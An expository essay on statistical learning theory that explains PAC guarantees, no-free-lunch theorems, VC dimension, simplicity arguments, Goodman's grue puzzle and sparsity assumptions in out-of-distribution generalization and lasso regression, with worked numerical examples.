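# Learning guarantees that depend on assumptions about the world, and what is learned when the assumptions fail

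## What does a learning theorem promise, and what does it assume?

Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies when a procedure that learns from examples will also do well on new cases. Its main results are guarantees, theorems that bound a learner's error given stated assumptions. Some assumptions are about how the learner gets its examples. Others are about the pattern behind the examples, for instance that only a few of the many recorded variables matter, which statisticians call sparsity. Assumptions about the pattern are often hard to check, and a learner that relies on one will return an answer even if the assumption is false.

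### Data, rules and risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a widely used textbook, introduces the vocabulary with a visitor to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya. The visitor notes the colour and softness of some papayas, tastes them, and wants to predict from colour and softness alone which papayas in the market will be tasty. The data are the m papayas tasted, each recorded as a set of features and a label, tasty or not. A rule is any function from features to labels. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. For yes/no labels the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for a quantity such as a baby's birth weight it is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The risk of a rule is its expected loss on a new case from the same source as the data, which under the 0-or-1 loss is the probability of a mistake.

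The learner cannot compute the risk, because it sees only data from the source. It can compute the training error, the share of the data that a rule gets wrong. The obvious procedure is to pick the rule with the lowest training error, but that rule can still have a high risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that gives every papaya in the data its observed label and labels all others bad. Its training error is zero, but if papayas are spread evenly over a region of colours and softnesses, and half of that region is tasty, its risk is one half, the same as a coin toss.

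Held-out error can reveal that a learner has only memorized its examples. The visitor sets some tasted papayas aside, lets the learner choose a rule from the rest, and then counts the rule's mistakes on the ones set aside. With a loss between 0 and 1 and v held-out examples, the held-out error lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2v)) of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.05. This result requires that the held-out examples come independently from the same source and play no part in the choice of the rule, but it assumes nothing about the pattern to be learned. It applies only after the learner has chosen a rule, and it doesn't guarantee that the rule's error will be low.

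To promise a good grade in advance, theorists restrict the learner to a hypothesis class, a set of rules chosen before the learner sees the data. For example, the visitor might allow only rules that classify everything inside some rectangle in the plane of colour and softness as tasty. With a small class, the learner is less likely to find a rule that fits the data by accident, but the class is also less likely to contain a good rule.

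### The form of a guarantee

Let W be a set of possible worlds, each consisting of a source of cases and a way of labelling them. A typical guarantee has this form: for every world in W, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a rule whose risk is at most ε. Here ε is the error that the user tolerates, and δ is the allowed probability of failure due to an unlucky sample. For example, on an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a visitor may taste only bad ones and conclude that all are bad. The probability is taken over the samples that the learner might have drawn, so it describes the reliability of the procedure before the data come in, not the probability that the particular rule it returned is good.

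Learning theorists call this "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning, and it goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*.

A guarantee of this form is an implication, so anyone who relies on it also assumes that the actual world lies in W. (Computer scientists prove other guarantees that need no such assumption, for example that an algorithm stops within a certain number of steps, but those don't cover how well a rule predicts new cases.) The theorem implies nothing about worlds outside W, and the learner may do perfectly well there. Likewise, a method without a guarantee is one for which nobody has yet found a suitable W and a proof. It may fail everywhere, or work in most places where people try it.

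The premise usually has two parts, one about how the examples are sampled and one about the pattern to be learned. In the standard theory, the sampling assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed source. *Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) states explicitly that the source must not change over time, a condition that is easy to overlook. The strictest common assumption about the pattern is realizability, which means that some rule in the hypothesis class has zero risk. *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, lists among the disadvantages of the basic PAC model that it needs realizability and a sampling process that does not work against the learner.

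An example of Valiant's separates the assumption of random sampling from the assumption of structure. Someone draws marbles at random from a very large urn to find out what types it contains. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. Suppose instead that the urn holds only S types. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are then enough to find, with probability above 1 − 1/h, representatives of all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, however common or rare each type is. Both urns are sampled at random, but the sample is informative about undrawn marbles only in the second, because of the structural assumption that limits the number of types.

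Theorists call such results distribution-free, a term that can mislead. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that it marks a contrast with traditional statistics, where people commonly assume that the data follow, say, a normal distribution. The results hold whatever distribution the cases come from, but the choice of hypothesis class still restricts the pattern. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) uses the more exact term "model-relative", because the theorems show that a learner is good relative to the prior knowledge that someone has built into its class. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts, from a family of impossibility results, that every procedure that works from data alone has some bias, so better mathematics will not remove this dependence.

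### Three features out of twenty

Suppose each case has 20 yes/no features and a yes/no label, and the label depends on at most three of the features. For example, the label might be "yes" exactly when feature 4 is present together with feature 9 or feature 17. The learning algorithm assumes that at most three features matter, but makes no assumption about which ones or how they combine.

In *Learning Juntas*, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) study the general version, in which the label depends on k out of n yes/no variables. They call such a rule a k-junta. They are motivated by a common practical problem in which each record is long, but the label depends on only a small, unknown part of it. For example, a property of a DNA sequence may depend on one short active stretch. A variable is relevant if changing it alone changes the label in at least one case.

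The class contains at most 1,140 × 256 = 291,840 rules. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20. Each choice gives 2⁸ = 256 rules, because three yes/no features have eight combinations of values and a rule assigns yes or no to each combination. The total is a slight overcount, because a rule that uses only feature 4 is counted once for every triple that includes feature 4. The number of distinct rules is 250,462, but the theorem requires only an upper limit.

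A learner for this class can use brute force. For each triple of features, it sorts the examples into eight groups by the values of those features, predicts the majority label in each group, and counts the exceptions. It then returns the rule with the fewest exceptions. This search generally takes roughly n^k time, and the main result of Mossel and colleagues is an algorithm that reduces this to about n^(0.7k). With 1,140 triples, an ordinary computer can run the brute-force search without this improvement.

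The number of examples that this learner needs follows from a short argument, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give for any finite class. Call a rule bad if its risk is greater than ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore agrees with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Write |H| for the number of rules in the class. There are at most |H| bad rules, and the probability that at least one of them fits all the data cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Now the true rule is in the class and makes no mistakes, which means that the learner, since it minimizes training error, also returns a rule with no mistakes on the data. It can fail only if some bad rule fits all the data too. Requiring that |H| · e^(−εm) be at most δ, and solving for m, gives

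m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

For 291,840 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 17.19, and dividing by 0.05 gives 343.8. So 344 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of new cases. We can check this directly. A rule that is wrong on 5% of cases fits all 344 examples with a probability of about 2 in 100 million. Multiplying that by 291,840 rules gives roughly 0.6%, which is within the 1% allowed.

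The size of the class enters the formula only through its logarithm, so using the exact count of 250,462 would save only three examples. Restricting the rules to three features saves far more. For the class of all yes/no rules on 20 features, the same formula gives about 14.5 million examples, although only 1,048,576 different combinations of the features exist.

The proof uses each assumption at a specific step. Independence lets us multiply probabilities across examples to get (1 − ε)ᵐ. The fixed source ensures that the examples test a rule on the same kind of cases that the guarantee covers. Valiant stressed that this guarantee is narrow, since teacher and learner need to agree only on most natural inputs, and what their rules do with unnatural ones is irrelevant. If features 4 and 5 always coincide in the source, a rule that uses feature 5 in place of feature 4 has zero risk and fully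 satisfies the guarantee, but it would fail once the two features differed.

The proof uses realizability only once, to guarantee that the learner can return a rule with no mistakes on the data. The count of bad rules doesn't depend on it, so whatever the true pattern, a bad rule from this class is still unlikely to fit 344 random examples perfectly. But without realizability, there may be no rule in the class that fits them perfectly. The learner may then have to return a rule that gets a fifth of the data wrong, and the proof puts no limit on that rule's risk.

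Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that realizability holds in most practical problems. We cannot be sure that a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness determines which papayas are tasty. Two papayas with the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case no rule based on those two features has zero risk, whether or not it is in the class.

### The light and the keys

In applied work, researchers can be quick to assume that a theorem's conditions hold in the world. *The World Is Simple* (Constantin, 2014) describes how this usually happens in image and signal processing. Researchers prove that an algorithm reaches a certain accuracy on images with a certain regularity property, get decent results on some examples, and then assume that most of the images anyone cares about have the property. Constantin's example is compressed sensing, a family of methods that reconstruct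 a signal from few measurements. The regularity property there is sparsity, which means that the image has very few non-zero coefficients when expressed in a suitable set of building blocks.

The proof covers the worlds in W, and the last step is to claim that the actual world is one of them. The trial in between supports that claim only modestly. An algorithm can succeed on a handful of images for reasons unrelated to the property in the theorem, and the images researchers pick for a demonstration may not resemble the ones users will bring. Constantin, who worked on a related problem, wrote that she was uncertain when sparsity assumptions apply.

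In an old joke about this sort of reasoning, a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a lamppost and asks whether he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites the earliest printed version known to O'Toole, from the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square. Another message under the same heading reproduces a 1945 version with both the drunk and the lamppost.

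By the 1960s, social scientists writing about methodology had taken a term from the joke, "the drunkard's search", for the habit of studying whatever is easiest to study. Discover magazine gives an example from medicine. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, which is easy to measure. By the magazine's figures, the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year before doctors looked at survival.

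In learning, the lit area corresponds to the class of patterns for which somebody has proved a theorem, and the keys correspond to the true pattern. A learner whose guarantee holds only within an assumed class returns a member of that class, whether or not the true pattern is in it. "Lamppost problem" is an informal label for this.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, the man may go home without his keys, and then he knows that he hasn't found them. The brute-force learner always returns an answer, because some triple of features always has the fewest exceptions, even when the label depends on all 20 features. Second, the man's search is absurd because he knows he dropped his keys in the park. A learner has no such information about what kind of rule determines the label, and its designer may have good reason to start with a kind that a theorem covers.

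## Why can no learner do without assumptions?

### Counting the rules that fit

The earlier example with 20 yes/no features assumed that at most three of them matter. Without that assumption, a rule may label each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs yes or no. If a learner has seen 10,000 distinct inputs with their correct labels, a rule that fits these data may still give either label to each of the remaining 1,038,576 inputs, so 2^1,038,576 rules fit the data perfectly.

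If a rule that labels each input yes or no fits the data, flipping its label for one unseen input gives another rule that fits equally well. All the fitting rules pair off this way, so any prediction the learner makes for that input is right under exactly half of them. More data don't help with the inputs that remain unseen, since the same pairing works even when the learner has seen every input but one.

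*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* uses a smaller example to show that all learners also have the same spread of good and bad results. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 ways of guessing. Each way of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Good results are much rarer with 20 features, where the learner's error on unseen inputs lies between 49.8% and 50.2% for more than 99.99% of the rules that fit the 10,000 examples.

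The assumption that at most three features matter leaves at most one rule from each pair in the class. Changing such a rule's label at a single input produces a rule that depends on all 20 features, which is outside the class. Two different rules inside the class use at most six features between them. If they disagree at one input, they disagree at every input with the same values of those six features, which is at least 16,384 inputs. A learner can therefore distinguish them from random examples, which is why a few hundred were enough in the three-feature problem.

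### An average and a worst case

David Wolpert, who published the best-known version of this result in 1996, called it a no-free-lunch theorem, a name he credits to the computer scientist David Haussler. If we average uniformly over all possible learning problems, a learner's expected error on inputs outside its sample is exactly one half. This holds for every learner and every sample that leaves some inputs unseen. The theorem also covers problems in which the label is partly random. It depends on the 0-or-1 loss and can fail for other ways of measuring error.

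Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He argued, for example, that cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method with the lowest error on held-out data, is no more justified than choosing the method with the highest. This is consistent with the guarantee for held-out error, because if there are many possible inputs, held-out error would correctly show that no method does better than chance in nearly all of the problems Wolpert averages over.

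The worst-case version requires a measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, it contains a rule that gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. For example, the rectangles in the plane of colour and softness with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. They shatter four papayas placed at the corners of a diamond because, for any subset of the four, some rectangle encloses it and leaves out the rest. They cannot shatter any five, since a rectangle that encloses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest papayas also encloses the fifth.

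The class of all rules on 20 features shatters the whole set of inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,048,576. The class of three-feature rules has a VC dimension of at most 17, because shattering 18 inputs requires 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different rules and the class has only 250,462.

Sutherland (2024) proves in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that if the number of examples m is at most half the VC dimension of a class, then for every learner there is a realizable problem on which its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof begins with 2m equally likely inputs that the class shatters, each labeled by a fair coin toss. Some rule in the class fits every possible labeling exactly, so the problem is always realizable. The sample contains at most m of the 2m inputs, so a new case is unseen with probability at least 1/2. On an unseen case the learner can only guess, and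 it is wrong half the time. Its risk, averaged over the coin tosses and the samples, is therefore at least 1/4.

If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling has an average risk of at least 1/4 over the samples. For that labelling, let p be the probability that the risk is 1/8 or more. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 otherwise, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the average is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

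With the class of all rules on 20 features, a learner can see 524,288 examples, half the number of possible inputs, and some problem will still defeat it in this sense. The theorem doesn't average over problems, and the risk includes inputs the learner has already seen. But the hard problem depends on the learner and the sample size. Another learner, whose class contains only the correct rule for that problem, solves it without any data. The theorem therefore rules out a universal learner, but it doesn't imply that all learners do equally well on the problems people actually face. If the VC dimension is infinite, each learner has a hard problem at every sample size, so no learner can have a PAC guarantee for the class.

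### Are all algorithms equally unjustified?

Some philosophers and computer scientists read these theorems as a proof that nobody can justify one learning algorithm over another. This reading relies on averaging uniformly over all labellings. If all labellings are equally probable, each label is an independent coin toss, and the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald remark that the uniform average amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. A sceptic who treats it as neutral is therefore making a strong assumption about the world.

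Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from data that this assumption is false. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. Nearly all strings are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one in 2⁹⁹ strings of a given length has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself. A uniform average over labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over labellings with no pattern.

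Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels are like this by using trained neural networks to compress them. A network assigns probabilities to the possible labels of each case, and a standard coding scheme stores likely labels in few bits. The researchers added the sizes of the compressed network and the decoding program to the size of the coded labels. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of labelled photographs, the total was well below the size of the plain list of labels, which would almost never happen with random labels. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, trained networks designed for photographs on them, and could still prove useful bounds on the error. They conclude that real problems share enough structure for one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity to handle many of them.

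This is strong evidence against the uniform average, at least for the kind of data that people collect. Researchers tend to collect data where they expect a pattern, so this sample of problems somewhat favours that conclusion. There is also a more basic limit, because compressing the labels we have doesn't determine the ones we haven't seen. Suppose a three-feature rule fits all 10,000 examples. Given the inputs, it compresses 10,000 labels into 18 bits, which practically rules out that the labels came from coin tosses. Yet at any unseen input, half of the 2^1,038,576 rules that fit the examples disagree with it. We have to assume that the unseen labels follow the same short description. (Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, builds in a preference for short descriptions.) This assumption is far weaker than "at most three features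 matter", and most people would accept it, but it is still an assumption about the pattern.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question how the theorems define a learning algorithm. In Wolpert's theorem, a learner is a function of the data alone, but many standard methods also need a hypothesis class as input. Minimizing training error is one such method. For any class of finite VC dimension, it is guaranteed that, with enough examples, the method's risk will probably be close to the lowest risk in the class. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, has no such guarantee. We can therefore justify minimizing training error over maximizing it, relative to a given class, without claiming anything about which class suits the world.

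The sceptic can correctly reply that once somebody has supplied a class, the resulting learner is again a function of the data alone, so it fails on some problem. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an argument that starts from a given class counts as a justification. Such an argument is what someone with good reasons for the class needs, but it gives no reason to expect low risk if the class was chosen because a theorem was available.

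### The case for simple classes

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg argues that theory gives a limited reason to prefer a simple class, even if no class has a justification independent of prior knowledge. His argument rests on the theorem that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A class is learnable if some method, given enough examples, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a rule whose risk is within ε of the lowest in the class, whatever the source of the data. The number of examples required is, up to constant factors, (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε².

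Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument. The end is a guarantee of this kind, and the means is a class with a low VC dimension. Anyone who wants the guarantee should therefore express what they know in the simplest class their knowledge allows. The argument doesn't depend on the world being simple. Prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity, because otherwise the best choice would be a class with one rule, which leaves nothing to learn.

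Simplicity here is a property of the class, and a simple class can contain arbitrarily complicated rules. The proof for the three-feature rules used only their number, so 344 examples would also be enough for any other 291,840 rules, even ones chosen at random. VC dimension also differs from the number of adjustable parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can separate arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points in any way.

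The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that such results offer no guidance on which small class to choose. If we pick a small set of rules in advance and one of them fits, we can trust it, but he attributes the fit to luck. Sterkenburg concedes this. The risk of the returned rule is the lowest risk in the class plus the extra risk from failing to find the best rule. The guarantee limits only the extra risk, and the lowest risk in a simple class may be high.

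In practice people often have too little knowledge to settle on one small class. Sterkenburg's sequel, a preliminary draft of October 2025 also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to regularization, the practice of adding a penalty for complexity to the training error. The user arranges many classes in a sequence, for instance rules that depend on at most one feature, at most two, and so on. Each class gets a weight w, and the weights sum to at most 1. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty proportional to

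√((VC dimension + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/m).

Sterkenburg argues that the user of this method may gain a lot and risks little. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best rule lies in the 25th class, the error margin in the guarantee is a little over half that of a learner that simply minimizes training error over the largest class. If the best rule lies only in the 100th, the margin is about 2% wider. With δ = 0.05, as in his example, the penalized method has the narrower margin whenever the best rule lies in one of the first 95 classes. The method is therefore sensible even for someone who doubts that the truth is simple.

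This comparison takes the sequence as given. Someone else could arrange the same rules in a different order and get a guarantee for that order too, but they would be "lucky" in different worlds. Penalizing the number of features favours worlds in which few features matter, and the argument does not show that ours is one of them. Sterkenburg also notes that large neural networks often predict well with extremely complex classes and no explicit penalty, so even the means-ends advice may describe current practice poorly.

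### Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what entitles us to expect that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot show that they will, because we can conceive of the opposite without contradiction, and past success cannot show it without already assuming it. The counting argument makes the first point precise, since for every rule that continues a pattern, another fits the same data and breaks it. The second point applies to replies that appeal to experience, such as Sutherland's claim that we know from experience which kinds of class tend to work, or Goldblum and colleagues' appeal to the datasets they compressed. Both are good reasons for anyone who already trusts induction, but neither would persuade Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead reject the demand for one general principle that the world is suited to induction. They argue that each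 inference starts from particular beliefs that nobody involved seriously doubts, and that learning theory can guide how we proceed from there. This leaves Hume's question unanswered, but it describes what a user of a learning algorithm can reasonably ask for.

### Green and grue

In 1946 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a puzzle about which patterns we should expect to continue. Let "grue" mean green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as needlessly complicated, because which word is simpler depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", meaning blue until 2030 and green from then on, would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen from then on".

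VC dimension gives no reason to prefer a class of rules over the class made by reversing every label those rules give after 2030. Sutherland points out that reversals of this kind leave the VC dimension unchanged. The usual guarantees give no reason either, because they cover only new cases from the same source as the data, and no example so far comes from after 2030.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose that a preference for rules that use few features can serve as the needed assumption. In their example, a learner predicts whether a stone is green or blue from two features, the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only e. Its grue counterpart gives the same answers before 2030 and the opposite answers afterwards, so it uses both e and t. A learner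 limited to rules that use one feature cannot return the grue rule.

Their general theorem assumes that the true rule depends on at most k of n features. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available on any fixed set of k features. After roughly (d + k ln n)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability every rule in the class that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on the training source. The same bound holds on any other source where the features used by the learned rule or the true rule, at most 2k in all, have the same joint distribution as in training. The remaining features may change in any way.

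Whether the two rules agree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features is unchanged, the probability of disagreement is also unchanged, and the ordinary guarantee still limits it. In the problem with three relevant features out of 20, the same 344 examples are therefore enough for every new source that preserves the joint distribution of the six or fewer features the two rules use.

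The features of the learned rule have to be included because the rule may use one that never varied in training. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It might have learned "cat", or a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both fit the training data perfectly. If "cat or dog" were itself a feature, a limit of one feature would exclude the second rule, but a limit of two would allow it. If the learner then returned that rule, the theorem would guarantee nothing for photographs with a yellow pixel. A user can see which features the learned rule depends on, but usually doesn't know which ones the true rule depends on, so they cannot fully check the condition.

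A second theorem does not require an exact match, only that anything reasonably common in the new source, judged by its relevant features, was not too rare in training. If it was up to ten times rarer in training, the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples, and if it never occurred there, no number of examples is enough.

Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on United States census data from 2024. They trained a linear classifier on about 65,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on about 16,000 other Californians and about 59,000 Texans. A penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients controlled how many of the 711 columns the classifier used. Its accuracy on Texans, averaged over the two income groups, was 81.7% with eight columns, 86.8% with about 100, 86.2% with about 450, and 77.3% with about 700. Most of the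 drop between 100 and 700 columns came when the penalty was almost absent. Accuracy on the held-out Californians was nearly the same with 100 columns as with 700, so data from California alone would not have revealed the difference. The experiment covers one pair of states and, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't test the condition in their theorem, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

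Goodman's reply about language applies to the theorem as well. Replace e by a new feature g, which equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards. A table with columns t and g carries exactly the same information as one with columns t and e. In the new table, however, the grue rule uses one column and the green rule uses two. Aaronson and colleagues start from the premise that experience always comes in distinguished features, such as sight and sound, and the theorem takes these as given. For a learning algorithm, the features are whatever columns somebody put in the table. (The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, depends on the coding of its variables in a similar way.)

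The paper partly remedies this by counting directions instead of columns. A rule may then depend on a few weighted sums of the features, so rotating the axes makes no difference. This requires more data, since the VC dimension can grow in proportion to n, whereas before it grew only logarithmically. The remedy also covers only linear changes of description, so it doesn't cover the step from e to g, which is not linear.

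Suppose emeralds will stay green and the learner receives the columns t and g. If it allows only rules that use one feature, it returns the grue rule, which fits all the data, makes no mistakes on held-out stones from before 2030, and mislabels every stone afterwards. The theorem is still true, but its premise is false, because the true rule depends on two features in these columns. Allowing two features makes the premise true, but then the learner can return either the green rule or the grue rule, since both fit the data. The guarantee also extends only to sources in which t is distributed as it was in training, so it doesn't cover any stones from after 2030.

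## What does the assumption of sparsity make possible?

### More unknowns than equations

Limiting a yes/no rule to three of 20 features cut the number of examples in the guarantee from millions to hundreds. Statisticians have studied the same kind of saving most closely in linear regression, which predicts a numerical outcome from a weighted sum of variables. They write n for the number of observations and p for the number of variables, and the model is

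y = Xβ* + w.

Here y lists the n outcomes, X is the n × p table of variables, β* lists the p true coefficients, and w is noise. Statisticians call X the design, even when the data don't come from a designed experiment.

When there are more variables (p) than observations (n), infinitely many coefficient vectors can fit the data exactly. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, give an example with two observations, three variables and no noise. The rows of X are (1, −2, −1) and (2, −3, −3), and the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0), so the outcomes are 1 and 2. The vector v = (1, 1/3, 1/3) gives 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 = 0 in the first row and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. We can therefore add any multiple of v to the true coefficients and still fit both outcomes exactly, for example with (4, 1, 1) or (0, −1/3, −1/3). If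 we assume that only one coefficient is nonzero, (1, 0, 0) is the only solution.

Exact sparsity means that at most s of the p coefficients are non-zero. This is rarely strictly true, so theorists also study approximate sparsity, where all coefficients may be non-zero but most are tiny. Raskutti and colleagues require the sum of |βⱼ|^q to stay below a fixed number R, for some q between 0 and 1. The closer q is to 0, the faster the coefficients must shrink when ranked by size. For example, the coefficients 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are all non-zero, but with q = 1 their sum stays below 1.65 however many there are.

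### Trying every subset

Best-subset search uses exact sparsity directly. For every set of s variables, the learner finds the coefficients with the smallest squared error, then keeps the set that fits best. The brute-force learner for three features did the same with yes/no rules.

Theorists judge the result by its estimation error and its prediction error. The estimation error is the sum of squared differences between the estimated and true coefficients. The prediction error is the average squared gap between the fitted and noise-free outcomes in the n observed rows, unlike the risk, which concerns new cases. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if the noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction error of best-subset search is at most of order σ² s log(p/s)/n for every design, however strongly the variables are correlated.

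If we knew in advance which s variables matter, least squares on those variables would have an expected prediction error of σ² s/n. The logarithm comes from having to find them. *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, lecture notes by Tibshirani and Wasserman, cites a 1994 result of Foster and George on how much this search increases the error. For large n and p, a penalized form of best-subset search has at most about (4 log p + 2) times the error of least squares on the right variables, and no method can guarantee less than about 2 log p times that error. For p = 10,000, these factors are about 39 and 18.

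The difficulty is computing time. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 variables out of 10,000, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost 10¹⁷ years. Finding the sparsest solution of a system of linear equations is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect no algorithm can do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Modern optimization software can often find good approximate answers. But Tibshirani and Wasserman also report later work in which best-subset search did well only when the signal was extremely strong compared with the noise, so a faster computer would not necessarily make it the best choice.

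### Penalizing absolute values

The lasso replaces the limit on the number of non-zero coefficients with a limit on their total size. It minimizes the squared error subject to |β₁| + … + |βₚ| ≤ t, where the user sets t. Ridge regression instead limits the sum of the squared coefficients.

The case of two variables shows why the lasso sets some coefficients to zero. The lasso limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so the allowed pairs form a diamond with its corners on the axes. Pairs with equal squared error form ellipses around the least-squares solution. If that solution lies outside the diamond, the lasso's answer is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the diamond. This is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The allowed region for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners, so the ellipse touches it on an axis only by coincidence.

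The lasso also has a penalty form, which minimizes

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|),

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of squared entries. Every budget t corresponds to some penalty strength λ, although the match between them depends on the data. If the variables are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the solution has a simple formula. Let zⱼ be the ordinary least-squares coefficient of variable j. Then the lasso's coefficient is

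sign(zⱼ) · max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0).

This operation is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, it turns least-squares coefficients of 2, −0.8 and 0.3 into 1.5, −0.3 and 0. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients would divide each least-squares coefficient by 1 + 2λ, which gives 1, −0.4 and 0.15.

The threshold arises because moving a coefficient from zero by a small amount b in the direction of zⱼ lowers the error term by about |zⱼ|b but raises the penalty by λb. The move therefore reduces their sum only if |zⱼ| is greater than λ. In ridge regression the penalty rises by λb², which is negligible for small b, so some movement away from zero almost always reduces the sum.

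A penalty on the sum of |βⱼ|^a produces zeros only if a is at most 1, and it is convex only if a is at least 1, so 1 is the only exponent that meets both conditions. Convexity makes the problem easy to compute, because an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

But the lasso can fail even when the truth is sparse and there is no noise. In the example with three variables, the absolute values of the true coefficients (1, 0, 0) add up to 1, while those of the false solution (0, −1/3, −1/3) add up to 2/3. Both fit the data perfectly, so the penalty favours the false one. Best-subset search with s = 1 finds the true one.

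### The main theorem

A guarantee for the lasso therefore needs an assumption about the design as well as about sparsity. Wainwright (2015), in *A primer on high-dimensional statistics*, gives a short proof for the budget form. Let S be the set of variables with non-zero true coefficients. The theorem assumes:

1. The outcomes follow the linear model y = Xβ* + w.
2. S contains at most s variables.
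3. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (Other distributions work if large values are about as rare.)
4. Each variable has an average square of at most 1.
5. The budget t equals the sum of the absolute true coefficients.
6. The design satisfies a restricted eigenvalue condition. For some γ > 0, (1/n)‖Xv‖² ≥ γ‖v‖² for every v whose absolute entries outside S add up to no more than those inside S.

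Then, with probability at least 1 − 2/√p, the squared estimation error is at most

48 σ² s log(p)/(γ² n).

In the sixth assumption, v is the difference between two coefficient vectors, and Xv is the difference between their predictions. The assumption requires that if the two vectors differ mostly on the relevant variables, their predictions also differ noticeably. The number γ measures how much they must differ, and under the fourth assumption it is at most 1. The three-variable example violates this requirement. In that example, S contains only the first variable, and the entries of v = (1, 1/3, 1/3) outside S add up to 2/3, which is less than the entry of 1 in S, but Xv = 0.

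The fifth assumption is unrealistic, since the user doesn't know the true coefficients. *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008) proves bounds of the same order for the penalty form, with λ of order σ√(log(p)/n). These bounds require knowing σ instead, as well as a stronger design condition, in which the entries of v outside S may add up to three times those inside. In practice people usually choose t or λ by cross-validation, which neither theorem covers.

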